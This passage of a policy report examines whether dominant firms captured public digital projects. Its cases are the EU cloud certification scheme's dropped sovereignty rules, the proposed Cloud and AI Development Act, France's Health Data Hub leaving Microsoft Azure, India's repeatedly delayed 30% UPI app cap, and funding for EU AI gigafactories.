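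Researchers can at least start with EN 18286. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law, and EN 18286 has been one since October. Anyone can now compare it with ISO/IEC 42001 to see which clauses remained after the line-by-line review. Researchers would need the committee's own records to learn who argued for keeping those clauses and who employed them.

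## How the meaning of a sovereign cloud was negotiated

A definition can weaken a public goal as much as a lost vote can, and it attracts less attention. European governments broadly agree that they want "sovereign" clouds, meaning cloud services with some protection from foreign control, but they have argued since at least 2022 about how much protection a service needs to count as sovereign.

### What a customer might fear

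If a hospital rents its computing from an American company, an American court might order the company to hand over patients' records. Storing the records in Frankfurt doesn't prevent this, because American laws such as the CLOUD Act bind the company wherever it keeps its servers. The usual answer is an ownership rule, which requires the provider to have its headquarters in the EU and to be free of foreign control. But a European provider with an office in New York may receive orders from American courts too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022), a business lobby, objected that European companies would have to stay out of foreign markets to be immune from foreign law.

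The hospital might also fear that the service will stop. *Technical is political* (Bômont, 2025), a paper for the EU's security studies institute, reports that Microsoft was suspected in May 2025 of suspending the e-mail of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor. Microsoft's president said the company had not cut off services to the court. A clearer case came in June 2026, when a leading American AI model was abruptly suspended. Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* describes this as a concrete demonstration of Europe's dependence. An ownership rule helps only partly, because a European provider may run on American software. The provider would also need to be able to maintain that software alone, or have a plan for replacing it.

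Or the hospital may want to leave when the price goes up. Ownership makes no difference here, because a European provider can lock customers in as tightly as Amazon can. To leave, the hospital needs open data formats and low exit fees. A service could therefore count as sovereign under a certificate that covers only ownership, even if its customers could never afford to leave.

### Voluntary promises on switching

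The EU first tried to reduce lock-in through the voluntary SWIPO codes. A working group convened by the Commission wrote two of them, one for rented infrastructure and one for online software. Providers chose which services to declare under the codes.

Scaleway complained in 2021 that the hyperscalers had hardly used the codes and that Google had not used them at all. Scaleway had an interest in saying so because, according to CISPE, it was one of the eight companies that declared the first 21 services under the codes. Google Cloud says in an undated statement that it follows the codes for its main services. Google may have signed up after Scaleway's complaint, or Scaleway may have counted only formal declarations.

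Binding law had a clearer effect. The EU's Data Act came into force in January 2024 and bans switching charges from 12 January 2027. Google announced free data transfers for departing customers on 11 January 2024, and Amazon and Microsoft followed in March, according to *Egress fees free switching programmes*, an appendix to a British competition inquiry. All three applied the change worldwide, three years before the European ban. The inquiry may also have encouraged them, but the SWIPO codes had been available for years without leading to similar offers. The offers covered customers who were leaving, so they did little for a hospital that wanted to keep using two clouds and move data between them.

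### How ownership rules entered the certification scheme

The argument over foreign control took place mostly inside a technical project. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the job of developing common security certificates, including the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS). Certification would be voluntary, but the EU's NIS2 Directive lets governments require important organisations, such as hospitals and energy companies, to use certified services. A rule in EUCS could therefore determine who could sell to much of the public sector.

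ENISA's first draft, in December 2020, had three levels of security. It required providers to disclose where they kept data and which countries' laws applied to them, but did not restrict who could own them. France, Italy and Spain then proposed stricter criteria for the highest level, according to Inside Privacy's *Implications of the EU Cybersecurity Scheme for Cloud Services*. The chair of the European Data Protection Board had also asked ENISA in 2021, on privacy grounds, for a level with strong guarantees against foreign access, according to Global Security Mag's *EUCS ensuring full transparency and protection for European cloud users*.

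By June 2022 the Commission had asked ENISA to add data sovereignty requirements to the cloud certification scheme. IAPP's *European Commission requests data sovereignty requirements for cloud services certification scheme* (2022) called them nearly identical to those of SecNumCloud, France's national certificate. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU digital sovereignty requirements* reports that a provider at the highest certification level would need a European headquarters, could "not be controlled by any non-EU entity", and would have to be independent of non-EU laws.

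Eleven governments objected in a joint paper, *Perspective on Cloud certification and data sovereignty under the Cybersecurity Act*. They were Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia and Sweden. Opponents argued that the rules put political criteria into a technical scheme and shut out too many companies. They also complained, reasonably, that the Commission planned to adopt EUCS through an implementing act, which Parliament and the Council of national ministers could not amend. This would have left a decision about Europe's relationship with American technology largely to the Commission and national cybersecurity experts.

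Germany's position was unclear. Bômont lists it among the supporters of the rules, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce reported in 2022 that Germany wanted ministers to decide, and the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Oceans Apart* (2023) cites observers who said Germany stayed silent at a meeting in May 2023. Its vote mattered because the eleven objectors could not have prevented a majority alone. Under the EU's usual rule, a majority needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65% of the population. The objectors had about 23% of the population, and adding Germany would have brought them to over 40%, enough to block a majority.

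### How the rules left again

The 2023 drafts were a partial retreat. A version leaked that August moved the headquarters rule and the strictest data-location rule into a new fourth level, "high+", for the most sensitive uses (Simon, Stephenson and Zivkovic, 2023, *Latest Draft of the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services*). American companies could still take part, but only as minority owners of a joint venture with a European company, according to GigaLaw's *Draft Document Sets Requirements for Non-EU Companies to Get Security Label*.

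That exception would have suited large European telecoms and IT companies, which, unlike small independent cloud providers, had the customers and capital to become Google's or Microsoft's majority partner. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) observes that European telecoms companies had mostly entered the cloud business by working with American providers and become "de facto resellers". A joint-venture rule would have strengthened their position in these partnerships without requiring them to build rival technology.

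France reportedly preferred the draft from before the concessions, and a coalition of twelve countries led by the Netherlands still opposed the sovereignty requirements. A new draft on 22 March 2024 removed them. Providers would only have to disclose where they stored and processed data and which laws applied, according to *EU drops sovereignty requirements in cybersecurity certification scheme, document shows* (Foo, 2024). This returned EUCS to roughly its 2020 position on ownership.

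European companies were divided. Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Airbus and 15 others asked governments to reject the new draft, according to DatacenterDynamics' *European companies criticize relaxed EU cloud contract bidding rules*. But banks, clearing houses, insurers and some start-ups had criticised the ownership rules, and 26 industry groups warned against discriminating between providers, as TechRadar's *New EU cloud security rules might discriminate against big firms* reported. The numbers are a poor guide to European opinion because European trade associations can have American members, as Bitkom and DigitalEurope do. Banks, however, have their own reason to want the widest choice of suppliers.

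Belgium, which was chairing the ministers' meetings, proposed a compromise that would let foreign providers reach the highest certification level and let individual countries add ownership rules for some buyers. Nordot's *Decision on cloud certification scheme delayed to mid-July* reported that most governments backed this. France asked for legal clarification, probably because a European certificate normally replaces national ones that cover the same services, so its own SecNumCloud certificate might have lost its force. The Commission had not explained which national additions it would allow. Agence Europe's *Adoption of European Cyber Certification Scheme postponed once again* reported that in June 2024 the scheme disappeared from the agenda of the expert group that was due to approve it. In 2025, 23 industry groups urged the Commission to adopt the looser draft, according to Foo, but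 the Commission had still not done so in June 2026.

### What licensed clouds protect against

While the scheme stalled, French companies developed their own compromise. The defence and electronics group Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's cloud technology, and Orange and the IT group Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's. A French company operates each service and deals with customers, while the American company licenses the software and supplies updates. Thales and Orange had earlier backed Cloudwatt, one of the two failed Andromède ventures.

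These arrangements offer fairly good protection from foreign courts. If an American judge orders Google to produce a French ministry's files, Google should have nothing to produce, because S3NS runs the servers. The remaining risks are that the software contains a hidden function that sends data out, which careful audits may catch, and that an American court orders the French owners, which also do business in the United States, to produce the files.

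Licensed clouds such as Bleu are weaker against a cut-off. If Washington banned Microsoft from supplying Bleu, the servers would keep running at first, but the updates would stop. A cloud platform without security updates becomes riskier every month, so a licence mainly gives the customer time to move, which is useful only if there is somewhere to move to.

Licensed cloud services offer almost no protection against lock-in and may make it worse. A ministry that had thought about leaving Microsoft for legal reasons can now keep the same tools, and its staff and software become more dependent on them. Bômont sees a similar effect from the hyperscalers' own "sovereign" services, which take up the part of the market reserved for sovereign providers and leave less room for European alternatives. The argument for licensing is that customers get modern technology immediately. Countries that face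 regular Russian cyberattacks give this a lot of weight, perhaps rightly.

### The Commission's criteria and the 2026 proposal

The Commission has also had to define sovereignty when buying cloud services for itself. In one purchase, it assessed providers against eight sovereignty criteria, using the scoring system that CISPE attacked.

Suppose there are eight criteria, each worth ten points. An American provider gets 2 for legal independence and 9 for each of the other seven, for a total of 65. A small European provider gets 10 for legal independence and 6 for each of the others, for a total of 52. The American provider gets the higher sovereignty score even though it is subject to American law. A buyer can prevent this by setting a minimum score for each criterion.

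The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission proposed on 3 June 2026, would create four "Union assurance levels", and a service would have to meet every minimum condition of a level to qualify for it. The Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the conditions, which differ from level to level mainly in who may control the provider and its software.

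| Level | Provider under foreign control | Software from foreign companies | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Few restrictions | The provider itself |
| 2 | Allowed with safeguards | Allowed with code audits and a migration plan | An outside auditor |
| 3 | Only from countries the Commission has recognised | Allowed with code audits and a migration plan | An outside auditor |
| 4 | Not allowed | Only if no foreign company controls its development | An outside auditor |

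All four levels require the provider to have a legal base in the EU and, with some exceptions, to keep customers' data there. Under the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), public bodies would have to buy at least Level 1. Governments would assess which activities matter for public order, and those activities would need Level 2, 3 or 4.

At Level 2, an American-owned provider would have to show that its parent cannot see customers' data, interrupt the service or make the provider enforce American sanctions. This is hard to audit, because the auditor must decide whether a subsidiary could resist its parent if an American court gave the parent an order. Bômont thinks the hyperscalers' sovereign services offer real technical protection but cannot entirely remove the risk of foreign interference.

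A company like S3NS or Bleu might reach Level 3, since the rules allow licensed foreign software at that level. But auditors would consider influence through "commercial links" as well as shareholdings, and a company whose whole product depends on one licence has a very strong link of this kind. Such a company seems unable to reach Level 4, because Google and Microsoft decide how the licensed software develops.

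None of the four levels covers hardware. A provider could reach Level 4 with servers full of American chips, and an American export ban could then stop it from adding servers or replacing old ones.

EUCS remains in the proposal as one condition among many. Levels 2 and 3 would require a cybersecurity certificate rated at least "substantial", and Level 4 one rated "high", with national certificates used until EUCS exists. The Commission now says certification is unsuited to sovereignty concerns that go beyond technical matters, which is close to what the eleven governments argued in 2022. This time, however, the ownership rules are in a proposed law, which Parliament and the Council can amend.

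### Two opposite complaints

Some critics have attacked the proposal as too weak, others as far too strict. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for the think tank Open Future, Irion and Warso (2026) find that it is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up European alternatives. About 70% of public-sector activities would stay at Level 1 because they do not affect public order, and Level 2 would allow "sovereign cloud" arrangements involving American hyperscalers. Irion and Warso also warn that the framework may become a ceiling, so a city that wanted stricter protection for its school records might struggle to demand it.

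The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association for technology companies, calls the same proposal discriminatory. Its press release, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026), warns of a "progressive market shutdown" and objects to excluding companies based on where they are headquartered instead of testing their security. CCIA also complains that each of 27 governments would decide which services need which level, and that private companies such as banks might eventually face the same restrictions.

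The two complaints contradict each other less than they seem to, because CCIA is mainly describing Levels 3 and 4, and Irion is mostly concerned with Levels 1 and 2. CCIA is right that Level 4 excludes American companies however secure they are. But its claim that no international provider could satisfy the framework is wrong for the lower levels, which explicitly provide for foreign-controlled companies. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, a law firm's summary, describes the approach as based on risk rather than exclusion. If Irion's estimate is right, the foreign-ownership limits could affect at most 30% of public activities. Those activities might account for more than 30% of spending, however, since defence and tax systems cost far more than a library's website.

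A lobby group for large American technology companies has put the cost of European measures to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers at up to €115 billion over a decade, according to *Les Big Tech américains avertissent l'Europe*. That is about €26 a year for each EU resident. The estimate comes from the industry that would lose sales, so it needs an independent check before anyone relies on it. Sponsored research had already featured in this debate in 2023, when CCIA commissioned ECIPE's *Building Resilience?*, a think-tank study that urged governments to drop the EUCS ownership rules, as MLex noted. The Commission, which has its own proposal to defend, expects public bodies' savings on IT systems to offset their costs.

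Parliament's research service (EPRS) still listed the proposal as legislation in progress on 18 November 2026. EPRS's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several European groups support it, while most of those who call it discriminatory come from outside the EU. CCIA asked lawmakers in June to abandon the proposal, but the title of its October position paper, *Making the Cloud and AI Development Act work*, suggests it now hopes to change the text. LeMagIT's *CADA Act* (2026) reported in late November that the final law might drop the draft's advantage for European providers.

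### Capture, lobbying or a conflict between states

The EUCS outcome is hard to call capture, partly because the scheme's purpose changed. In 2020 the purpose was a common security certificate, and removing the ownership rules did not move the project away from that. But in 2022 the Commission asked for the scheme to provide immunity from foreign law, a goal the 2024 draft abandoned.

American companies tried to bring about that change by issuing public statements, working through the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU) and paying for research. AmCham EU's *Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS)* (2023) called the headquarters and ownership rules discriminatory, and CCIA later said the same of the 2026 proposal. This is ordinary lobbying, and opposition from a large group of governments better explains the result. The Baltic states wanted the strongest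 available defence against Russia, and the objectors generally distrusted political tests in a security certificate. Calling this a case of capture would require evidence that companies had changed a government's position.

But the governments' preferences were not entirely independent of the incumbents. Bômont notes that the Netherlands and Poland already had agreements with large American providers. A government whose ministries run on Microsoft's cloud may defend Microsoft's access without being asked, because switching would be expensive and disruptive. This dependence can protect an incumbent at least as well as lobbying, but it counts as capture only if the incumbent did something to influence the decision.

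Supporters of strict rules had commercial interests too. French companies had spent heavily to meet SecNumCloud requirements, and a European version would have turned that spending into an advantage in 26 other countries. The EUCS dispute is best described as a real conflict between states, with companies lobbying on both sides. The deadlock helped the hyperscalers more than it helped their rivals, because they already had most of the customers and could keep signing contracts while governments argued.

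The 2026 proposal may produce better evidence than EUCS did. EUCS drafts mostly reached the public through leaks, but members of the European Parliament submit their amendments publicly. If lawmakers open Level 3 to American-owned providers, researchers can compare the adopted amendments with the wording companies proposed, and check whether anyone offered a security reason for the change.

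## Public systems that depend on private firms to run them or reach users

A government can write strict rules for a public system and still lose control of it, because the system relies on things that private firms own. The bottom layers of a digital service are chips, data centres and basic software, and the top layer is the app or website that people use. The public body often controls only the layers between, such as a database or the rules for moving money. A firm that provides the bottom layers might raise its prices, or a foreign government might order it to stop supplying the public system. A firm that runs the app or website might become so familiar to users that the public body hesitates to restrict it.

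The risk of relying on a private firm depends on how quickly the public body could replace that firm. A ministry that can move to another host in a week faces little risk, but a project that needs Nvidia's AI chips may have no alternative supplier. A public project can depend on a supplier without being captured by it.

### Andromède and its two clouds

Andromède, a French plan for a shared computing service, depended on domestic firms. The service was meant to cut costs for ministries and companies, according to France-IX's *A page is turning for the French sovereign cloud*. But the partners fell out and split the public money between two rival clouds. Orange and Thales added €150 million to the state's €75 million to create Cloudwatt in 2012, and SFR and Bull did the same for Numergy.

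Each company therefore had about €225 million in backing. Orange held 44.4% of Cloudwatt, the state 33.3% and Thales 22.2%, according to the government press release *L’Etat annonce l’acquisition par Orange de sa participation dans Cloudwatt* (Direction générale des Entreprises, 2015). The state could have outvoted Orange with Thales's support, but that would not have brought Cloudwatt customers.

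Cloudwatt and Numergy had promised combined sales of nearly €1 billion for 2017, according to Cloud Temple, a French provider in the same market. In 2014 Cloudwatt sold €2 million and Numergy €6 million, together less than 1% of that target. Most of Numergy's sales were to SFR, its main shareholder. Ministries were among the intended users, but Cloudwatt's sales to all customers that year were less than 3% of what the state put into it.

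In March 2015 Orange bought the state's and Thales's stakes in Cloudwatt and moved the company's staff into its own business cloud division. The government called this the start of a second phase, after a first phase that had built computing capacity in France. It also said it would keep investing in Numergy, but SFR later took that company over. Orange shut Cloudwatt down in early 2020.

The partners' quarrel changed the project, but it is hard to argue that they profited from it. Orange ended up with staff and data-centre capacity that public money had helped pay for, and the government's announcement gave no price. But Orange's share of the original funding comes to about €100 million, a lot to spend on a business with €2 million in sales. The state needed partners that could build and run data centres, though not necessarily these ones, since France already had specialist hosting companies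 such as OVH.

### Why the Health Data Hub chose Microsoft

The Health Data Hub is a public body that runs its own platform but rents the infrastructure underneath it. A French law created it in July 2019 to help researchers use health data, such as the national health insurer's records of the care it has paid for. Researchers work on the data in secure online spaces and can take out only anonymised results. The Hub's acting director, Laurent Vilbœuf, told a parliamentary inquiry under oath that by March 2026 it had 110 staff and was supporting about 250 research projects (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 6*, 2026).

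The journalist Leo Marchandon reported that the government chose Microsoft's cloud, Azure, in 2019 without a competitive tender. The official reason was that no other provider could do the job. Vilbœuf said that several market studies since 2019 had seemed to show that other cloud providers could not offer all the functions and security the platform needed. His successor, Hela Ghariani, gave examples of what was missing in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 33* (2026), including tools for managing users' identities and encryption keys, and a service for running Kubernetes, software that manages large numbers of programs across many servers.

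The inquiry's chairman, Philippe Latombe, doubted that the studies were fair. He said one had named Amazon and Microsoft as the only options, and that French providers apparently did not have to answer the same questions as American ones. Vilbœuf, who arrived in late 2025, could not say how officials had conducted the studies.

Such a study can also favour the firm already in place for a less sinister reason. The Hub inherited a prototype that ran on Azure, and its engineers built their security around the services available there. A later study compares the supplier of a working system with others that would have to reproduce it. Any function the others lack looks like a reason to stay, even if the engineers could have managed without it had they started elsewhere.

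The 2026 selection gives some support to this explanation. The Hub listed more than 350 requirements, and none of the eight bidders met all of them, but this time officials decided they could work around the gaps with reasonable delay and without giving up security. Ghariani attributes the change to great improvements in French and European services since 2023, including new functions the Hub had been waiting for. She is probably right, but the government had also become more willing to accept an imperfect substitute.

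### What the regulator and the courts said

France's data protection authority, CNIL, warned from the start that American law might reach the data. Marchandon reported that it refused to approve a permanent transfer of the full national dataset to the platform. But in December 2023 it accepted Microsoft as host for some of the health insurer's data, a decision that prompted a critical question in the Assemblée nationale.

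The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, was less worried. Vilbœuf said it had judged the risk of American access very low, though not zero, because of the platform's safeguards. The Hub replaces patients' identities with codes twice, encrypts stored data and can refuse Microsoft's engineers access. When the inquiry asked whether the data stay encrypted while Azure processes them, which is when a host could most easily read them, Vilbœuf promised to check.

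None of these safeguards helps if the service stops. Vilbœuf said that if Microsoft had to cut off updates, security updates would stop first. Licensed clouds such as Bleu have the same weakness.

CNIL's refusal left the Hub without its own copy of the main database, so it has to send instructions to the health insurer, whose staff extract the data for each project. Vilbœuf admitted that researchers still wait too long. The choice of host therefore hurt the project's main purpose, even though nobody has shown that an American authority ever obtained a patient's record.

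Vilbœuf said it also damaged the Hub's relations with hospitals and research institutes. In December 2026, Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Plateforme des données de santé* reported that France's national auditors had endorsed the end of the Hub's role as the single point of access to university hospitals' data. Distrust of Microsoft may be one reason, but hospitals also regard their data as valuable and may not want to share them through anyone.

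### An 18-month move that took more than six years

In 2020 the health minister, Olivier Véran, promised to replace Microsoft within 18 months. As an intermediate step, the government planned for the Hub to keep a copy of the insurer's database on Oracle software. It expected this system to be ready by May 2027, but dropped the plan after officials concluded that a full move to another cloud would take about as long and cost less.

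The Hub published its requirements on 9 February 2026 and announced in late April that it had chosen Scaleway, which had left Gaia-X in 2021. Scaleway's offer was among the cheapest. The company was still seeking SecNumCloud certification when the Hub chose it, according to Compare the Cloud's *Scaleway picked as sovereign cloud host for France's Health Data Hub*.

A binding 2024 law known as SREN probably helped. It requires operators that handle sensitive data to use clouds protected from access under foreign law, according to ActuIA's *AI and Health Data*. ActuIA also gave summer 2026 as the date for the new platform, but the Hub missed that target. In June 2026, Pulse+IT's *France moving Health Data Hub to sovereign cloud provider* gave early 2027 as the date for replacing Azure.

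On that timetable, the research projects' data are still on Azure in late 2026. The main reimbursement database remains with the health insurer, and Scaleway is due to host a copy once the Hub has passed a security audit and obtained CNIL's permission. Ghariani said Azure would have to keep running for 12 to 18 months during the transition, because the Hub has more than 250 projects and will not stop them while it builds a replacement.

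Money seems to have played little part in the delay. Azure cost about €10.5 million before tax from 2019 to February 2026, less than the Hub now spends on staff in a year. Vilbœuf said there was no real exit charge, since the Hub pays for what it uses. The main burden of leaving is running two platforms at once and rebuilding the software, which takes up developers who would otherwise be improving the service. Ghariani said the Hub had prepared for a change of host since 2019, but until such a plan is tested, it is weak evidence that the Hub could move.

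### Whether Microsoft changed the Hub

Officials chose Azure and renewed the arrangement, and nobody has produced evidence that Microsoft rewrote the Hub's aims or prevented it from leaving. The Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026), the inquiry's final report, calls the project a failure on every front, from data protection to performance. It also attributes the exit from Microsoft to firmer direction of the project, which suggests that the government could have acted sooner.

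The Hub spent about €10 million on consultants, nearly as much as on Azure. Most of the consultants came from Capgemini, which co-owns Bleu. At first, the consulting firms supplied up to ten people a month. Vilbœuf described their role as support. But the inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, suggested that a consultant who coordinated the work and wrote down its requirements was already close to making decisions.

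Microsoft told the same Assemblée nationale inquiry that it leaves bidding for French public contracts to resellers and to integrators, which assemble systems for customers. It said these partners earn nearly €6 for every €1 that Microsoft bills in France. An integrator may therefore have good commercial reasons to recommend Microsoft without being asked to. It is unknown whether this happened at the Hub. Vilbœuf had no information about the original choice, and he found Capgemini only in supporting roles after 2020.

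On this evidence, the Hub was dependent rather than captured. It needed a large cloud supplier in 2019 and may have needed an American one for a while, but it is much less clear that it needed an American one for seven years.

### India's public payment system and its private apps

India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which lets people move money instantly between bank accounts, depends on private firms for the layer above its central system. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), the umbrella body for retail payments, runs the central system and writes the rules.

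When a customer scans a shop's code with PhonePe, an app owned by Walmart, and enters a PIN, PhonePe sends the payment request through a partner bank to NPCI's system. NPCI then has the customer's bank debit the customer's account and the shop's bank credit the shop's account. PhonePe never holds the money, and the shop may use a different app. Any approved app can do the same job, so in principle customers can switch at any time.

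Two apps handle most UPI payments. PhonePe carried 45.1% of payments in October 2026 and Google Pay 31.9%, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026). If PhonePe failed for a day, the other apps would have to handle 82% more payments than usual to make up for it.

Interoperability lets users switch apps but doesn't give them a reason to. The business is also hard to enter because UPI has no merchant fee, a charge that shops would pay on each purchase. Apps have to fund advertising and cashback offers from other income, which is easier for a company backed by Walmart or Google than for a start-up. NPCI also held back one potential rival, WhatsApp, by letting it add UPI users only in phases until the end of 2024, Deccan Chronicle reported.

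### The 30% cap

In November 2020, NPCI announced that no outside app could carry more than 30% of UPI payments, measured over the previous three months. NPCI's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2021) sets out how the cap would be enforced. An app gets a first warning when it reaches 25% and a second above 27%. Above 30%, it must stop accepting new users. NPCI can grant exemptions of up to six months, during which the app may still accept up to half of new users. Existing users can keep paying as before. The cap does not apply to banks' own apps.

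Apps that were already too large had until the end of 2022 to comply. NPCI extended that deadline to the end of 2024 and then to 31 December 2026. On 30 November 2026 Business Standard reported that a third extension was likely, though NPCI had not decided.

UPI handled 23.2 billion payments in May 2026, according to Business Today's *UPI processed 23.2 billion transactions in May* (2026). Applying the October shares to that total gives a rough estimate of how many payments would have to move.

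| App | Share | Above the cap | Payments to move each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhonePe | 45.1% | 15.1 points | 3.5 billion |
| Google Pay | 31.9% | 1.9 points | 0.4 billion |
| Both | 77.0% | 17.0 points | 3.9 billion |

All the other apps together carry 23% of payments and would have to carry 40%, so their business would need to grow by about three quarters if UPI as a whole did not grow. PhonePe accounts for nearly all of the excess. Google Pay is close enough to the limit that it might comply within months.

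### Why delay makes the cap harder to enforce

The two apps' combined share is down from 85.1% in October 2024, and the excess over the cap has fallen from about 25 percentage points to 17. But they handled nearly eight in ten payments when NPCI first proposed the cap, according to Mint, so their share is roughly the same six years later.

UPI handled just over 2 billion payments in November 2020. If both apps were above the limit then, their combined excess was around 20 percentage points, or 0.4 billion payments a month. UPI has since grown so much that the excess is now 3.9 billion a month. The share of payments that has to move is slightly smaller, but the number is about ten times larger, and so is the number of users the move might annoy.

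The way the cap is enforced makes this worse, because users who join an app before the deadline can stay. Each extension gave PhonePe two more years to add users. A company that expects another extension also has little reason to slow its growth.

If PhonePe stopped taking new users and its existing users kept making the same number of payments, UPI would have to grow by half before PhonePe's share fell to 30%. At 25% growth a year, that would take almost two years. But people tend to use UPI more as they get used to it. If PhonePe's existing users made 12% more payments each year, it would take almost four years.

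A cap on new users also has less effect as fewer people remain to sign up. PhonePe's chief executive, Sameer Nigam, told Business Standard that UPI had 450 million users and could still gain another 600 million, to argue that rivals have plenty of room to grow. The same figures are a good reason to enforce the cap soon, while there are still enough new users to direct to rivals.

### Whether the apps changed UPI

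PhonePe opposes the cap. Nigam says the company's size doesn't deter competitors or investors. Its technology chief, Rahul Chari, calls the risk of depending on one app "a solved engineering problem", because users can switch to another. That is a reasonable answer to concerns about a brief outage, but engineering is less able to prevent a dominant app from gaining influence over the rules.

NPCI's procedure allows it to fine an app and to block new users from its central system, so PhonePe could not ignore an order. But the number of people who rely on PhonePe protects it, because NPCI would have to explain to new customers why they can't use the country's most popular payment app. NPCI drafted an apology for apps to show those customers.

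The repeated extensions are a measurable retreat from a public goal, and they benefit the two incumbents. But there is no published evidence that either company caused them with a threat or a private deal, and NPCI's reluctance to disrupt payments is enough to explain them. UPI relied on popular apps to grow, and it now depends on them so heavily that NPCI cannot easily enforce its limit on them.

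NPCI also wanted smaller apps to have more money first. A merchant fee on some payments above ₹2,000 was due to begin on 15 October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *UPI volumes will largely remain intact despite new MDR rollout* (2026), but it had not begun by the end of November. A person familiar with the matter told Business Standard that it would have been easier to decide on the deadline if the fee had been in place. The fee may help smaller apps less than NPCI hopes, because PhonePe and Google Pay will collect most of the income if it follows the number of payments, and they can also spend it on winning customers.

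NPCI might also raise the cap. Even at 40%, PhonePe would be five points over.

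## Public computing capacity for AI

Training a large AI model requires thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, which few universities, public bodies or small firms can afford. Governments have therefore begun to fund public compute, which is computing capacity for AI paid for at least partly with public money. France's Health Data Hub could replace Microsoft because several companies offered roughly what it needed, but a public AI project has far fewer suppliers to choose from.

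The founders of a public computing facility have to decide who pays for the machines, who owns them, who gets time on them, and whose chips and software they use. Dominant firms can influence each of these decisions. A company that pays for most of a data centre will expect most of its capacity, and a chipmaker whose software researchers already know may win the contract without lobbying.

### The EU's AI gigafactories

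The largest European project is a set of AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training and running AI models. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced them at a Paris summit in February 2025, as part of a €20 billion public-private scheme. *The AI Gigafactory* (Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou, 2026) describes the aim as training frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and competing with the American hyperscalers.

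Interest was high at first. The European Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025) reported proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries. In January 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) made EuroHPC, the joint body through which the EU and national governments buy supercomputers, responsible for supporting the sites. On 30 July 2026, EuroHPC opened the call for tenders for up to seven sites in two sizes. The figures below come from EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) and give chip numbers in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022.

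| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips, phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips, phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money, phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

National governments must at least match the EU's money. The EU has committed funds only for phase 1, because phase 2 depends on its budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments and Parliament still have to agree. Without phase 2, the sites would be much smaller. The first phase of a medium site would roughly match JUPITER in Germany, Europe's most powerful public machine, which already has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s.

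The European Commission presented its call for AI gigafactories as a €30 billion effort, with €10 billion from public budgets and €20 billion from investors (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). The EU has committed €1 billion. The minimum national match would bring that to €2 billion, or about 7% of the €30 billion.

On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the deadline for bids had moved from 12 November to 3 December because nobody had submitted an offer. This is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since bidders for a contract this complicated often wait until the last few days. Two weeks later, EuroHPC extended the deadline for the medium sites to 4 February 2027 because, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*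 (2026), some governments needed more time to get the money through their national budgets.

At least two groups have made their plans public. Portugal has backed a site at Sines with up to €200 million for computing time (The Portugal Brief, *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid*, 2026). A group made up of Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton plans to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026). EuroHPC expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and they will then have 18 months to start operating.

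### What 17% buys

The EU can pay up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. The host country, sometimes with other countries, must at least match the EU's contribution. The private partners pay the rest of the construction costs and all the running costs.

The 2026 regulation allowed public funders to pay either through a construction grant or by buying computing time in advance. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the call uses only the second. Public payments begin when a site opens and continue for five years. Taxpayers therefore don't lose money on a site that never opens, but the private partners have to raise all the construction money first, which is easier for large companies than for small ones.

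For example, a large site might cost €4 billion to build and €2 billion to run for five years. If all the construction money went on computing equipment, the EU would pay €680 million and the host country would pay the same. This €1.36 billion of public money would cover 34% of the construction cost, but only 23% of the €6 billion total.

The real share would be lower, because "computing equipment" covers chips, storage, networks, racks, their cooling and software, but not land, buildings or general utilities. The third case below assumes that the phase 2 money is never paid and the private partners build the full site anyway.

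| Illustrative case | Public money | Share of construction | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All €4 billion is equipment | €1.36 billion | 34% | 23% |
| €3 billion is equipment | €1.02 billion | 26% | 17% |
| Phase 1 money only | €0.4 billion | 10% | 7% |

A medium site that cost €4 billion would first reach a different limit, the €500 million cap on EU spending. If the host country only matched that amount, public funding would total €1 billion.

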